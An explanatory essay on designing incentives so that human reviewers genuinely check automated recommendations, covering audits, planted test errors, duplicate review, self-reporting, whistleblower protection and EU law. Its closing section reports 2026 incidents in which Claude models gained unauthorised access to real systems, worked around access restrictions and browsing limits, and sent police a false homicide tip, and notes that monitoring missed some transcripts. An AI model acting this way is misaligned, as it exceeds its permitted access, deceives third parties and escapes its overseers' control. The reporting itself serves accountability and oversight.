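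Comparing each bill with the previous one would miss a gradual increase. If a vendor billed for ten more false complex files each month than the month before, it would be charging for 120 extra a month by the end of a year without a suspicious jump between bills. The comparison would also miss a vendor that had overbilled from the start. The office should therefore audit a random sample of early bills and compare later bills with the results. If the mix of claims changes, the office needs a new sample.

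Audits are harder to design when a vendor can hide a problem. *Audit Evasion* (2024) models a problem that starts at an unpredictable time, is visible only to the agent, and does more harm the longer it lasts. The principal chooses when to audit and how to share the cost of fixing the problem. The best plan runs in repeated cycles and usually keeps the timing of audits random. Fixed dates are better only if the agent is not very good at hiding the problem and cannot afford to fix it alone. Most vendors that overbill could just stop, so the exception probably doesn't apply to them.

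### When people can choose their cases

A long record can still mislead if people improve it by avoiding difficult cases. From 2007 to 2019, the American agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, flagged kidney transplant centres whose patients' survival rates fell below a threshold. Flagged centres faced a demanding review and could lose their Medicare contracts. Survival improved, especially at weaker centres, but some centres took high-risk patients off their waiting lists and turned down riskier kidneys.

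A transplant centre judged on its average survival rate has an incentive to refuse high-risk patients. Suppose a centre has 90 patients with a 95% chance of survival and ten with a 60% chance. Its expected average is 91.5%. By refusing the ten, it can raise the average to 95% without improving anyone's care, although six of them would probably have survived a transplant.

Akin and Heumann, in *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming*, work out the best policy for a regulator in this position. Centres differ in ways the regulator cannot see, such as how easily they can hire surgeons. Each can raise its survival rate by investing in better care or by refusing the sickest patients. The regulator sees only the average survival rate and can sanction a centre only by flagging it, which harms both the centre and the public, for example when patients have to move elsewhere.

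In their model, the regulator should never flag centres that are good enough, even though these centres could do better. To push the best centres harder, the regulator would have to reserve the lowest chance of a flag for even higher survival rates, and so flag centres below those rates more often. The gain from extra investment at a few top centres is too small to justify flagging so many others.

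Even under the best policy, strong centres invest less than they should, while weak ones face such demanding targets that they refuse too many patients. Akin and Heumann cite medical studies which found that low-performing centres became more selective under the American scheme, while high-performing ones did not change how they chose patients. About 40% of centres had no chance of being flagged between 2007 and 2015. These facts are consistent with the model, but they do not show that the actual threshold was close to the best one.

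Akin and Heumann also see promise in making some reviews random. Under one proposal in the United States, the top group of centres would never be reviewed, the bottom group would always be reviewed, and the two groups in between would face a 10% and a 50% chance of review. This weakens the incentive to refuse a few patients to clear a single cutoff, though some good centres will face unnecessary reviews.

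The claims office could treat full performance reviews the same way while still auditing everyone's files at random. It might always review someone with ten flags in a year, but review only half of those with nine and a tenth of those with eight. A careful reviewer's yearly chance of a full review would rise from 3.2% to 5.6%, but the tenth flag would matter less.

The transplant regulator cannot tell how many suitable patients a centre turned away, but the office can assign the files itself and record every one that a reviewer hands back. If a reviewer with an excellent record returns 60 difficult files a month and colleagues return five, the office should audit some of the returned files before rewarding the reviewer.

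## Making human reviewers check automated recommendations

The audits in earlier sections look through finished reviews for signs that the reviewer checked the recommendation. An office can also test reviewers by slipping in a file whose correct answer it already knows. This helps because the record of a confirmed denial does not show whether anyone read the file.

### Bob and the till

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, illustrates the problem with a story about Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills and report any mismatch. She is too busy to count the money herself, so she has to rely on his report.

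If Ann pays Bob a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. If she pays him a bonus for every mismatch, he will report mismatches without opening the till, and if she pays him a bonus for finding none, he will report none without opening it. Under all three schemes, Bob's pay depends on nothing beyond his report, which he can make without counting.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot tell which report will earn his wage until he has counted the money.

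### Planted errors in the claims office

The claims office can copy Ann by planting errors in the reviewers' queues. Each plant is a file with a denial that the office knows is wrong. Suppose for now that the software makes no mistakes of its own, and that a share μ of the files are ordinary and the rest are plants. The office pays *a* for answering "no error" on an ordinary file, *b* for answering "error" on a plant, and nothing for a wrong answer.

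| What the reviewer does | Average payoff per file |
|---|---|
| Checks the file and answers correctly | μ*a* + (1 − μ)*b* − *g* |
| Answers "no error" without reading | μ*a* |
| Answers "error" without reading | (1 − μ)*b* |

Checking is at least as good as always answering "no error" if (1 − μ)*b* ≥ *g*, and at least as good as always answering "error" if μ*a* ≥ *g*. The smallest payments that satisfy both conditions are

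$$a = \frac{g}{\mu}, \qquad b = \frac{g}{1-\mu}$$

If 2% of the files contain planted errors and a check takes effort worth 4 euros, the office pays 4.08 euros for a correct "no error" and 200 euros for a correct "error". A reviewer who checks earns an average of 8 euros per file, or 4 euros after subtracting the effort. A reviewer who guesses also averages 4 euros, whichever answer they choose. Checking is therefore no worse than guessing, and slightly higher payments make it better.

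At 8 euros a file, the office would pay 80,000 euros a month for 40,000 euros' worth of effort. However, only the differences between the payments affect the incentive, so the office could keep its reviewers on a fixed salary and deduct 200 euros for a missed plant and 4.08 euros for a false alarm. Since 200 euros is also the penalty ceiling, at least 2% of files must be plants. If only 0.5% were, the deduction for missing one would have to be 800 euros. Rahman likewise finds that very rare tests need very large payments, which may not be feasible.

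This scheme needs 200 planted cases a month, compared with 417 audits, because an audit misses half of all skipped checks. Planted cases are cheaper as long as each costs less than 125 euros to make.

Planted errors compare less favourably with audits if careful reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of planted errors, the share of plants has to rise to 2.5%, and a reviewer who reads every file will still miss two or three plants a month and lose about 500 euros. Under audits, the same reviewer would lose 83 euros because of false flags. An office that uses planted errors would have to raise salaries to compensate or choose errors that any careful reader would catch.

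### Real errors among the plants

The software does make mistakes (5% of denials in the earlier examples), so a reviewer who finds an error cannot tell whether it is planted or real. The chance that it is planted is about 29%, so reporting it is still worth far more than the 4.08 euros at risk. But charging reviewers for finding real mistakes would be absurd, so someone should read each reported error before the office counts it as a false alarm.

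If a second reader is going to check the reported errors anyway, the office could do without plants and instead pay reviewers 80 euros for every real error the second reader confirms, with a small charge for false alarms. At an error rate of 5%, that would be enough to make checking worthwhile. But if the vendor improved the software so that it wrongly denied only 0.5% of claims, the bonus would have to rise to 800 euros. Better software gives reviewers less reason to read when only real errors earn a bonus, but the office can choose how many plants to use.

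In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly observe, based partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, that an AI agent that nearly always works can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Expected error rates can also affect how thoroughly AI reviewers check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked financial drafts, 30% of which contained errors. It looked up 7.2 fewer figures on average when told that the error rate was only 3%. That experiment did not involve people, but it suggests that an office should tell its reviewers how common planted errors are and keep only their locations secret.

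### Keeping plants secret and harmless

Rahman's contract fails if people share the answers. The employee who creates the plants could tell a friend which files to watch for, or reviewers could warn each other about a particular claimant. Giving each reviewer different plants prevents most of the warnings between reviewers. Rahman also assumes that the principal can prove afterwards which cases were plants. The office should register each plant with someone outside the review team before using it. Otherwise, a manager short of money could deny that a file was a plant to avoid paying for the right answer.

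Planted errors also have to look like the real errors that matter. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes pictures of bombs on the X-ray images that airport screeners watch. A screener who had learned to recognise the artificial pictures could spot every one and still miss a real bomb.

People catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

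If the claims office planted only wrong dates and misspelt names, its reviewers would score well but might still miss most misread policies. The office can test for this by comparing how often reviewers catch planted errors with how often they catch the real errors in its random sample. A large gap would mean the planted errors are too easy or too recognisable. Harder ones are more realistic, but careful reviewers will miss more of them, so the penalty for a single miss should be smaller.

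A planted test case can also do harm if it is processed as a real claim. If a reviewer confirms a planted denial, the office's computers must stop it before a letter goes out. Test cases are safest when the claimants are invented. Rahman suggests avoiding harmful tests altogether by having the reviewer report on something harmless, such as the colour of a colleague's socks. Similarly, the office could put a code word on page nine of some files and ask reviewers to enter it. This would show that they had opened page nine, but not that they had thought about the claim.

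### Giving the same file to two reviewers

If creating planted test cases is too difficult, the office can compare reviewers with each other. *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable* (Bohren and Kravitz, 2013) studies a firm that cannot verify any answer itself. The firm gives some tasks to a second worker and bases pay on whether the two workers' answers agree. The workers monitor each other, so the firm needs no separate supervisors.

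In one example, a website pays people to screen images, of which 5% are obscene. Looking at an image takes effort worth 2 cents. A worker who approves an image without looking will agree with a careful colleague 95% of the time, so if workers are paid only when they agree, looking raises the chance of being paid by only five percentage points. If the website can withhold pay but not impose fines, it has to offer each worker at least $0.02/0.05, or 40 cents, per image to make looking worthwhile. Two workers therefore cost at least 80 cents per image.

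The firm can reduce this cost by assigning ten images at a time, having a second worker repeat some of them, and paying only if all the repeated answers match. One careless answer then puts the pay for all ten at risk, and the cost falls to just under 10 cents per image.

The claims office could charge a reviewer 200 euros for disagreeing with a colleague. If careful reviewers never made mistakes, a reviewer who confirmed every recommendation without reading the file would disagree with a careful colleague on 5% of shared files. To deter this, the office would have to give 40% of all files to a second reviewer. Those 4,000 extra checks would take 16,000 euros' worth of effort, which is less than the audits cost.

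This result depends heavily on how accurate careful reviewers are. If they catch 80% of wrong denials, two careful reviewers will disagree on 1.6% of shared files, while a careful reviewer and one who skips the checks will disagree on 4%. The office would then have to duplicate 83% of its files, and a careful reviewer would lose about 1,300 euros a month to honest disagreements. A third reader could decide who was right, but this would add to the expense.

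Duplicate review has one clear advantage over plants, because the second reading corrects real mistakes. Its main weakness is that if all reviewers confirm everything without reading it, they will always agree and none of them will lose money. Adding a few plants solves this, because agreeing with a colleague does not protect a reviewer who has missed a known error.

### Experiments that varied pay

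A reviewer can have a good reason to follow software that is less accurate than they are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that someone who cares only about pay and effort accepts an AI's answer whenever

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the effort of deciding alone, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If deciding alone takes 4 euros of effort and a right answer is worth 20 euros more than a wrong one, this person will follow an AI that is up to 20 percentage points less accurate.

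The researchers tested three kinds of pay on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they could accept the AI's label or choose their own. They could earn at most £1.80 under any of the schemes.

| Pay for each correct answer | Accepted the AI's label | Chose to decide alone, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
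| 3p, plus 3p for deciding alone | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for deciding alone when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's label. Some participants admitted choosing to decide alone only to collect the bonus, then copying the AI's answer. The third column overstates this behaviour, because people who work out more answers themselves will also agree with the AI more often, either by chance or because both are right.

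The differences in accuracy are much less convincing. A gap of one percentage point between groups of 60 people whose individual scores varied widely could easily be due to chance, although Holstein and colleagues report the differences as highly significant. The targeted bonus looked most useful on pictures that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The bonus also made the work more tiring, and participants finished fewer pictures.

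Two other experiments found little benefit from bonuses. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra 75p if they finished in the most accurate 10%, with no meaningful effect. The incentive was weak, worth 7.5p on average, and the task may have been too hard for extra effort to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not improve people's overall performance, with or without AI help. It seemed to help on harder examples, but the statistical evidence was borderline.

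The effort of disagreeing had a clearer effect. People rejected fewer of the AI's figures when Beck and colleagues required them to type in the right figure after each rejection. They missed more errors but also made fewer false corrections, so accuracy did not fall. An insurer that demands a written explanation for every override, but none for a confirmation, should expect fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken. It could instead ask for one sentence for either decision.

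Many laboratory participants have little at stake, so laboratory studies may make reviewers look more careless than they are at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. The survey suggests many of the other participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. But experts also know more, so incentives may not explain the whole difference.

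None of these experiments tested Rahman's contract, and none varied whether people had to answer for their decisions. They show that pay can change how people use an AI's advice, but not that any of these bonuses reliably improves their decisions.

### Public correction in tennis

Professional tennis offers evidence on accountability, although in tennis the machine reviews the human. From 2006, players could challenge a line call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, show on a stadium screen where the ball had landed. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions in the earlier matches too, so the researchers could judge the calls in both periods by the same standard.

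The threat of correction changed which mistakes officials made. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls just inside the line, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points. Officials apparently preferred wrong "in" calls because they were less awkward to correct. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so after a reversal the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

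The study found no sign that officials took less care because a machine would catch their errors. Within 100 millimetres of the line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, but the shift also appeared in a comparison of the same tournaments before and after adoption, although that estimate was less precise.

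A similar shift could happen in the claims office. If reviewers lose 200 euros for missing a planted error but nothing for a needless override, they will override at the slightest doubt. The small charge for false alarms in Rahman's contract prevents this.

### When reviewers should see less of the prediction

An office might also give its reviewers a score showing how likely each denial is to be wrong. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that the most informative score is not always the best. In Xu's model, a principal designs a prediction that everyone can see, then decides each case directly or leaves it to an agent who has extra information but different preferences.

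Suppose the office wants to overturn any denial with at least a 20% chance of being wrong. Reviewers dislike the paperwork, so they overturn a denial only if that chance is at least 50%. Reading a file reveals a warning sign in 80% of wrong denials and 4% of correct ones. Without a score, a warning sign means a 51% chance that the denial is wrong, so reviewers overturn it.

Now suppose the score divides the files into two equal groups, with 2% of denials wrong in one group and 8% in the other. In the 2% group, a denial with a warning sign has only a 29% chance of being wrong. The office would still want to overturn that denial, but the reviewer confirms it.

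| | Wrong denials overturned each month | Correct denials overturned each month |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see no score | 400 | 380 |
| Reviewers see the score | 320 | 184 |

Showing reviewers the score prevents 196 needless payments but leaves 80 more people wrongly refused. An office that wants denials overturned once the chance of error reaches 20% values correcting one wrongful denial as much as avoiding four needless payments. For that office, the 80 wrongful refusals are as bad as 320 needless payments, so it does better to hide the score.

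When full information is not best, Xu's solution is usually to make the prediction as informative as possible about one kind of case and vaguer about the other. Here, the office would clearly mark the most doubtful denials and give reviewers less reassurance about the rest. If reviewers want the same thing as the office, the office should show them everything. The model assumes that the office knows its reviewers' preferences and that reading takes no effort. In practice, a reassuring score might also persuade reviewers not to open the file.

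Xu also shows that a human decision-maker is worth having only if their information can change the decision and the office agrees with whichever decision results. Otherwise the office does at least as well by deciding alone, and a rule that always requires a human can make decisions worse.

### When the organisation does not want the check

The discussion so far assumes that the organisation wants its reviewers to check the recommendations. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses that justified it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

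According to the documents, Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled, and expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It has also said PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and does not use AI.

If the reports are accurate, the doctors were doing what the company measured, not shirking. A former medical executive said that reviewing each denial by hand would have required hiring many more doctors. Planted errors could not have solved this problem, because Cigna would have had to choose to plant them.

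Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge rejected Cigna's argument that its plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge let plaintiffs pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, but found that three plaintiffs could not sue over the PxDx system because Cigna had evidence that it had not used the system to deny their claims.

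In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, both sides in the case proposed that arguments over whether the patients can sue as a group run from October 29, 2026 to March 15, 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws are meant to give organisations an incentive to have people check automated recommendations. One is the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 25, 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still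 demand human intervention and contest the decision.

European data protection authorities say that a decision falls outside this rule only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and their involvement is more than a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. An insurer whose reviewers confirm denials without reading them may therefore be making solely automated decisions under the law.

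The second law, the AI Act, entered into force on August 1, 2024. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand the systems' limits, notice their own tendency to rely on them too much, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

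Under the Act's original text, these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, so an organisation should check the current text before relying on either date. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers eligibility for public benefits and the pricing of life and health insurance, but it does not expressly mention handling private insurance claims, so these duties might not apply to the claims office's software.

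Neither law gives an individual reviewer much reason to read the next file. Organisations pay the fines, and making reviewers aware of automation bias does not compensate them for 4 euros of effort. Passi and Singh warn that people who oversee AI agents can end up taking the blame for failures they had neither the time nor the authority to prevent. At 20 minutes a check, 24 files fill a reviewer's eight-hour day. If the office raised the load to 35 files, a penalty for missed plants would punish reviewers for not having enough time.

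The laws give the office a reason to create its own incentives. If a regulator asks whether human involvement is genuine, a record of how many realistic planted errors reviewers caught would be much better evidence than a log showing only that they opened 10,000 files.

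## Getting errors and violations reported

Audits and planted errors cost money and still miss many errors and violations that somebody often already knows about. A reviewer remembers which files they skipped, a colleague may have seen them do it, and the organisation may hold records that no outsider has read. Whether any of them reports it depends largely on what happens to them afterwards.

### A small, certain charge for owning up

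A reviewer who skips a check and keeps quiet can expect to lose *pdF*. At the claims office's lowest workable audit rate, this is 0.0417 × 0.5 × 200, or about 4.17 euros. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how an enforcer can use that figure. Suppose the office lets reviewers declare a skipped check and pay a fixed charge *r* instead of risking the full penalty. A reviewer who has skipped a check will declare it if

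$$r \le pdF$$

Someone deciding whether to skip compares the effort saved with the smaller of the two amounts. If *r* equals *pdF*, the smaller amount is still 4.17 euros, so the new option doesn't make skipping more attractive.

At a slightly higher audit rate of 4.5%, checking a file costs the reviewer 4.18 euros (4 euros of effort and 18 cents in expected false flags), while skipping the check and hiding the skip costs 4.50 euros. The office can then set the charge for an admitted skip between these two amounts. At 4.30 euros, admitting the skip costs less than hiding it, and doing the check costs less than either.

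Some reviewers will still skip checks, because the effort a check takes varies from day to day. A reviewer with a migraine may value that effort at 10 euros and skip the check under any of these rules. Suppose this happens 500 times a month. At the lowest audit rate, audits would expose about ten of the skipped checks. If the reviewers declare all 500, the office can give those files to someone else, and the charges roughly pay for that person's effort. Under the earlier assumptions about the software, this would correct about 20 wrongful denials. The office would also save 1,250 euros on the 21 audits it would otherwise have done on those files, but it must keep auditing the rest so that reviewers have a reason to declare the checks they skip.

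Kaplow and Shavell point out a second advantage: people who report bear a sanction that is certain rather than uncertain. Most reviewers would rather lose 4.17 euros than take a 2% chance of losing 200.

The scheme is weaker if people learn their own chance of being caught before they decide whether to report. *Heterogenity and Optimal Sef-Reporting* models this case. Suppose a reviewer skips a check and then learns whether the file has a 1% or a 7.33% chance of an audit, each equally likely. Hiding the skipped check then costs 1 euro or 7.33 euros on average. If declaring it costs 4.17 euros, the reviewer hides it when the chance is 1% and declares it when the chance is 7.33%, so skipping costs only 2.58 euros on average and becomes worthwhile. The paper finds that when people's chances are spread evenly over a range, a wider range calls for a smaller discount. The claims office can avoid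 most of this problem by closing declarations before it draws the month's audit lottery.

A charge may also change how people think about the violation. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Reviewers who now feel bad about skipping a check might come to see 4.17 euros as the price of skipping it. That does little harm if a colleague actually reads the file, but the office should watch the number of declarations and cap them if it rises.

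### When to charge nothing

The charge suits a skipped check because the reviewer chose to skip it and gained from doing so. Suppose a reviewer reads a file properly but misunderstands a clause about water damage, and realises a week later that the denial was wrong. The reviewer gained nothing from this mistake, so there is no gain for a charge to cancel. If the claimant has a 20% chance of appealing and winning, and a lost appeal costs the reviewer 50 euros, staying silent costs the reviewer 10 euros on average. Any charge above 10 euros for reporting the error would keep the reviewer quiet and leave the claimant unpaid, so the office does better to charge nothing.

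American aviation has used a version of this amnesty since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has no other violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. The FAA had started a similar programme in 1975 but turned to NASA because people hesitated to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them.

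Without such exclusions, amnesty encourages carelessness. A reviewer in the claims office could skip all 500 checks in a month, report every omission and save 2,000 euros' worth of effort. Even an amnesty limited to honest mistakes can reduce care, because it covers the extra mistakes a reviewer makes by reading too fast. Pilots have a reason to be careful even under an amnesty, because they are on the plane themselves. The claims office lacks this safeguard, since a careless reviewer loses nothing when a claimant goes unpaid.

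The office can therefore forgive each reported mistake but keep measuring every reviewer's error rate in its random sample, which reporting does not affect. It should not reward teams for filing few reports, because a team that reports 30 near misses a month may simply be more candid than one that reports three. Developers face a similar trade-off when they reward AI agents for admitting failure.

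### The colleague who saw it

Some people will never report themselves, whatever incentive the office could accept. For example, a team leader might tell reviewers to confirm files without reading them so that the team meets its target. The reviewers know about it, but the team leader controls their shifts and appraisals.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models this situation. The office first announces how often it will investigate after a report and how often without one. The team leader then decides whether to misbehave, and can privately threaten to punish the witness if an investigation follows. Finally, the witness decides whether to report. The team leader can see whether an investigation takes place but never sees the report.

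In the paper's main numerical example, misconduct is worth 5 to the team leader and an investigation costs a guilty one 10. The witness values an investigation of a guilty leader at 4 after reporting and at 1 after staying silent. Inflicting retaliation of size *r* on the witness costs the leader 20*r*. If the office investigates a share σ₁ of reported cases and σ₀ of the others, the witness reports when

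$$\sigma_1(4-r) \ge \sigma_0(1-r)$$

The leader therefore has to threaten retaliation of about (4λ − 1)/(λ − 1) to silence the witness, where λ = σ₁/σ₀. The leader has to carry out that retaliation only when an investigation happens anyway. This has the following consequences for four policies.

| Reported cases investigated | Unreported cases investigated | Cost to a guilty leader of letting the witness report | Cost of silencing the witness | Outcome |
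|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | Misconduct and no reports |
| 50% | 5.2% | 5.0 | 5.0 | No misconduct |
| 100% | 5.2% | 10 | 4.9 | Misconduct and no reports |
| 100% | 5.4% | 10 | 5.0 | No misconduct |

The obvious policy, in the top row, fails completely. An investigation proves that somebody talked, so the leader's threat deters people from talking and the leader never has to carry it out. The office receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

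If about one in twenty unreported cases is investigated, silence no longer protects the witness from retaliation, and the leader sometimes has to carry out a threat, at a loss, against someone who kept quiet. The leader then gains 5 from misconduct but loses at least 5.

Surprisingly, behaviour is worse in the third row than in the second, even though the office investigates twice as many reports, because an investigation has become better evidence that someone made a report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that the cheapest policy can mean ignoring some reports, as in the second row, but they acknowledge that a government which did this might appear to be protecting the guilty. With these payoffs, the office has little reason to take that risk, because it can act on every report if it investigates 5.4% of unreported cases instead of 5.2%.

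### What it costs to protect the source

If an insurer had 100 well-behaved team leaders, this policy would needlessly investigate about five of them in every round. These investigations cost money and are unpleasant for the innocent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that investigating innocent leaders can also backfire, because leaders gain less from staying honest if they may be investigated anyway. The cover that protects genuine witnesses also makes it harder to trace false accusations to malicious ones.

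The claims office can follow up a tip about a reviewer without adding audits. It already audits about 21 of each reviewer's files every month, so it can choose some of those files with the tip in mind. The reviewer sees the usual number of audits and learns nothing about the tip from them. The office should leave the hand-picked files out of its estimates of how common skipping is, because they are not a random sample.

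Counting reports is a poor way to judge such a policy, because zero reports can mean honest leaders or frightened witnesses. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first raising the rate of unprompted investigations until people start to report. The office then raises the rates of investigation with and without a report in proportion, for instance from 20% to 40% after a report and from 2% to 4% without one. Because the ratio stays the same, an investigation reveals no more than before about whether the witness reported, and only a change in behaviour can explain a change in reports. If reports concerned 30% of teams under the lower rates and 12% under the higher ones, misconduct must have fallen by at least 18 percentage points. This holds only if the two groups of teams are comparable, which the office can ensure by assigning them at random.

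Until 2004, the British panel that examined company accounts acted only on complaints. It then began to investigate some firms every year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose from about four a year to about 50. One explanation is that auditors, who depend on their clients for fees, could now complain without exposing themselves, because an investigation no longer implied that someone had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this an anecdote with other possible explanations. The panel might have attracted more complaints anyway because it had become visibly more active.

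An experiment at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh provides stronger evidence. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers by phone and, for some of them, automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints. A manager who saw a complaint on file could not know whether the worker had made it. The overall rate of real complaints is still easy to calculate. If the system turns 20% of answers into complaints at random and 24% are recorded as complaints in total, then 5% of workers really complained, because 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24.

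Under direct questioning, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threatening behaviour. The random complaints raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, to about 6%, 7% and 14%. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, the researchers assigned 2,245 workers at random to nine groups with different combinations of techniques, so differences between the workers are unlikely to explain the rise. The experiment shows that cover makes people more willing to report harassment, but it does not test whether managers behave better as a result.

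### An organisation that would rather not know

The legal department may resist a manager's proposal to re-read a random sample of denials. At a 5% error rate, the sample would create written evidence that the insurer wrongly refuses about 500 claims a month.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, explains why the lawyers may be right. Under strict liability, a firm pays for its employees' violations however hard it tried to prevent them. Looking for violations then lowers the firm's expected penalties by discouraging employees from committing them, but raises those penalties by making the remaining violations more likely to come to the authorities' attention.

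Suppose employees commit 100 violations a year if the firm doesn't monitor them, outsiders discover 5% of these, and the firm pays 10,000 euros for each one discovered. The expected bill is 50,000 euros. A compliance team costing 20,000 euros would cut the violations to 40, but half of those would come to light, so the total bill would rise to 220,000 euros. The firm therefore saves 170,000 euros by not having the team, although the team would prevent 60 violations. Doubling the penalty makes the incentive worse, because the saving rises to 320,000 euros.

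Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, reply that the penalty should depend on what the firm did about the violation. In the example, the firm becomes willing to look for violations if the penalty for each one it finds and discloses is 1,500 euros, because 20 such penalties plus the compliance team cost 50,000 euros. Alternatively, the law could leave the penalty for disclosed violations at 10,000 euros and charge a firm that never looked 44,000 euros for each violation that outsiders discover.

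American sentencing guidelines for organisations contain a large discount of this kind. A firm with the standard starting score faces a fine of one to two times a base amount. If it promptly reports the offence, cooperates and accepts responsibility, the range falls to between 5% and 20% of that amount. Rewarding monitoring as well is harder, because a court can see whether a firm reported an offence, but a compliance team that examines very little may look much like a diligent one. A firm could also confess to small violations to earn trust while keeping quiet about a large one.

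### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, faced this choice several times in 2026. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed, so the public learned of the incidents only because the company looked for and reported them.

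Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

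Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

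The case that drew most attention began on July 18 with an automated test in which Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

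The tip went into the site's spam and never reached an investigator. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates that notice to October 7, which was 81 days after the model submitted the tip. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable".

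A deadline can shorten the time between noticing a problem and reporting it, but how soon a company notices depends on how closely it watches its own tests. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

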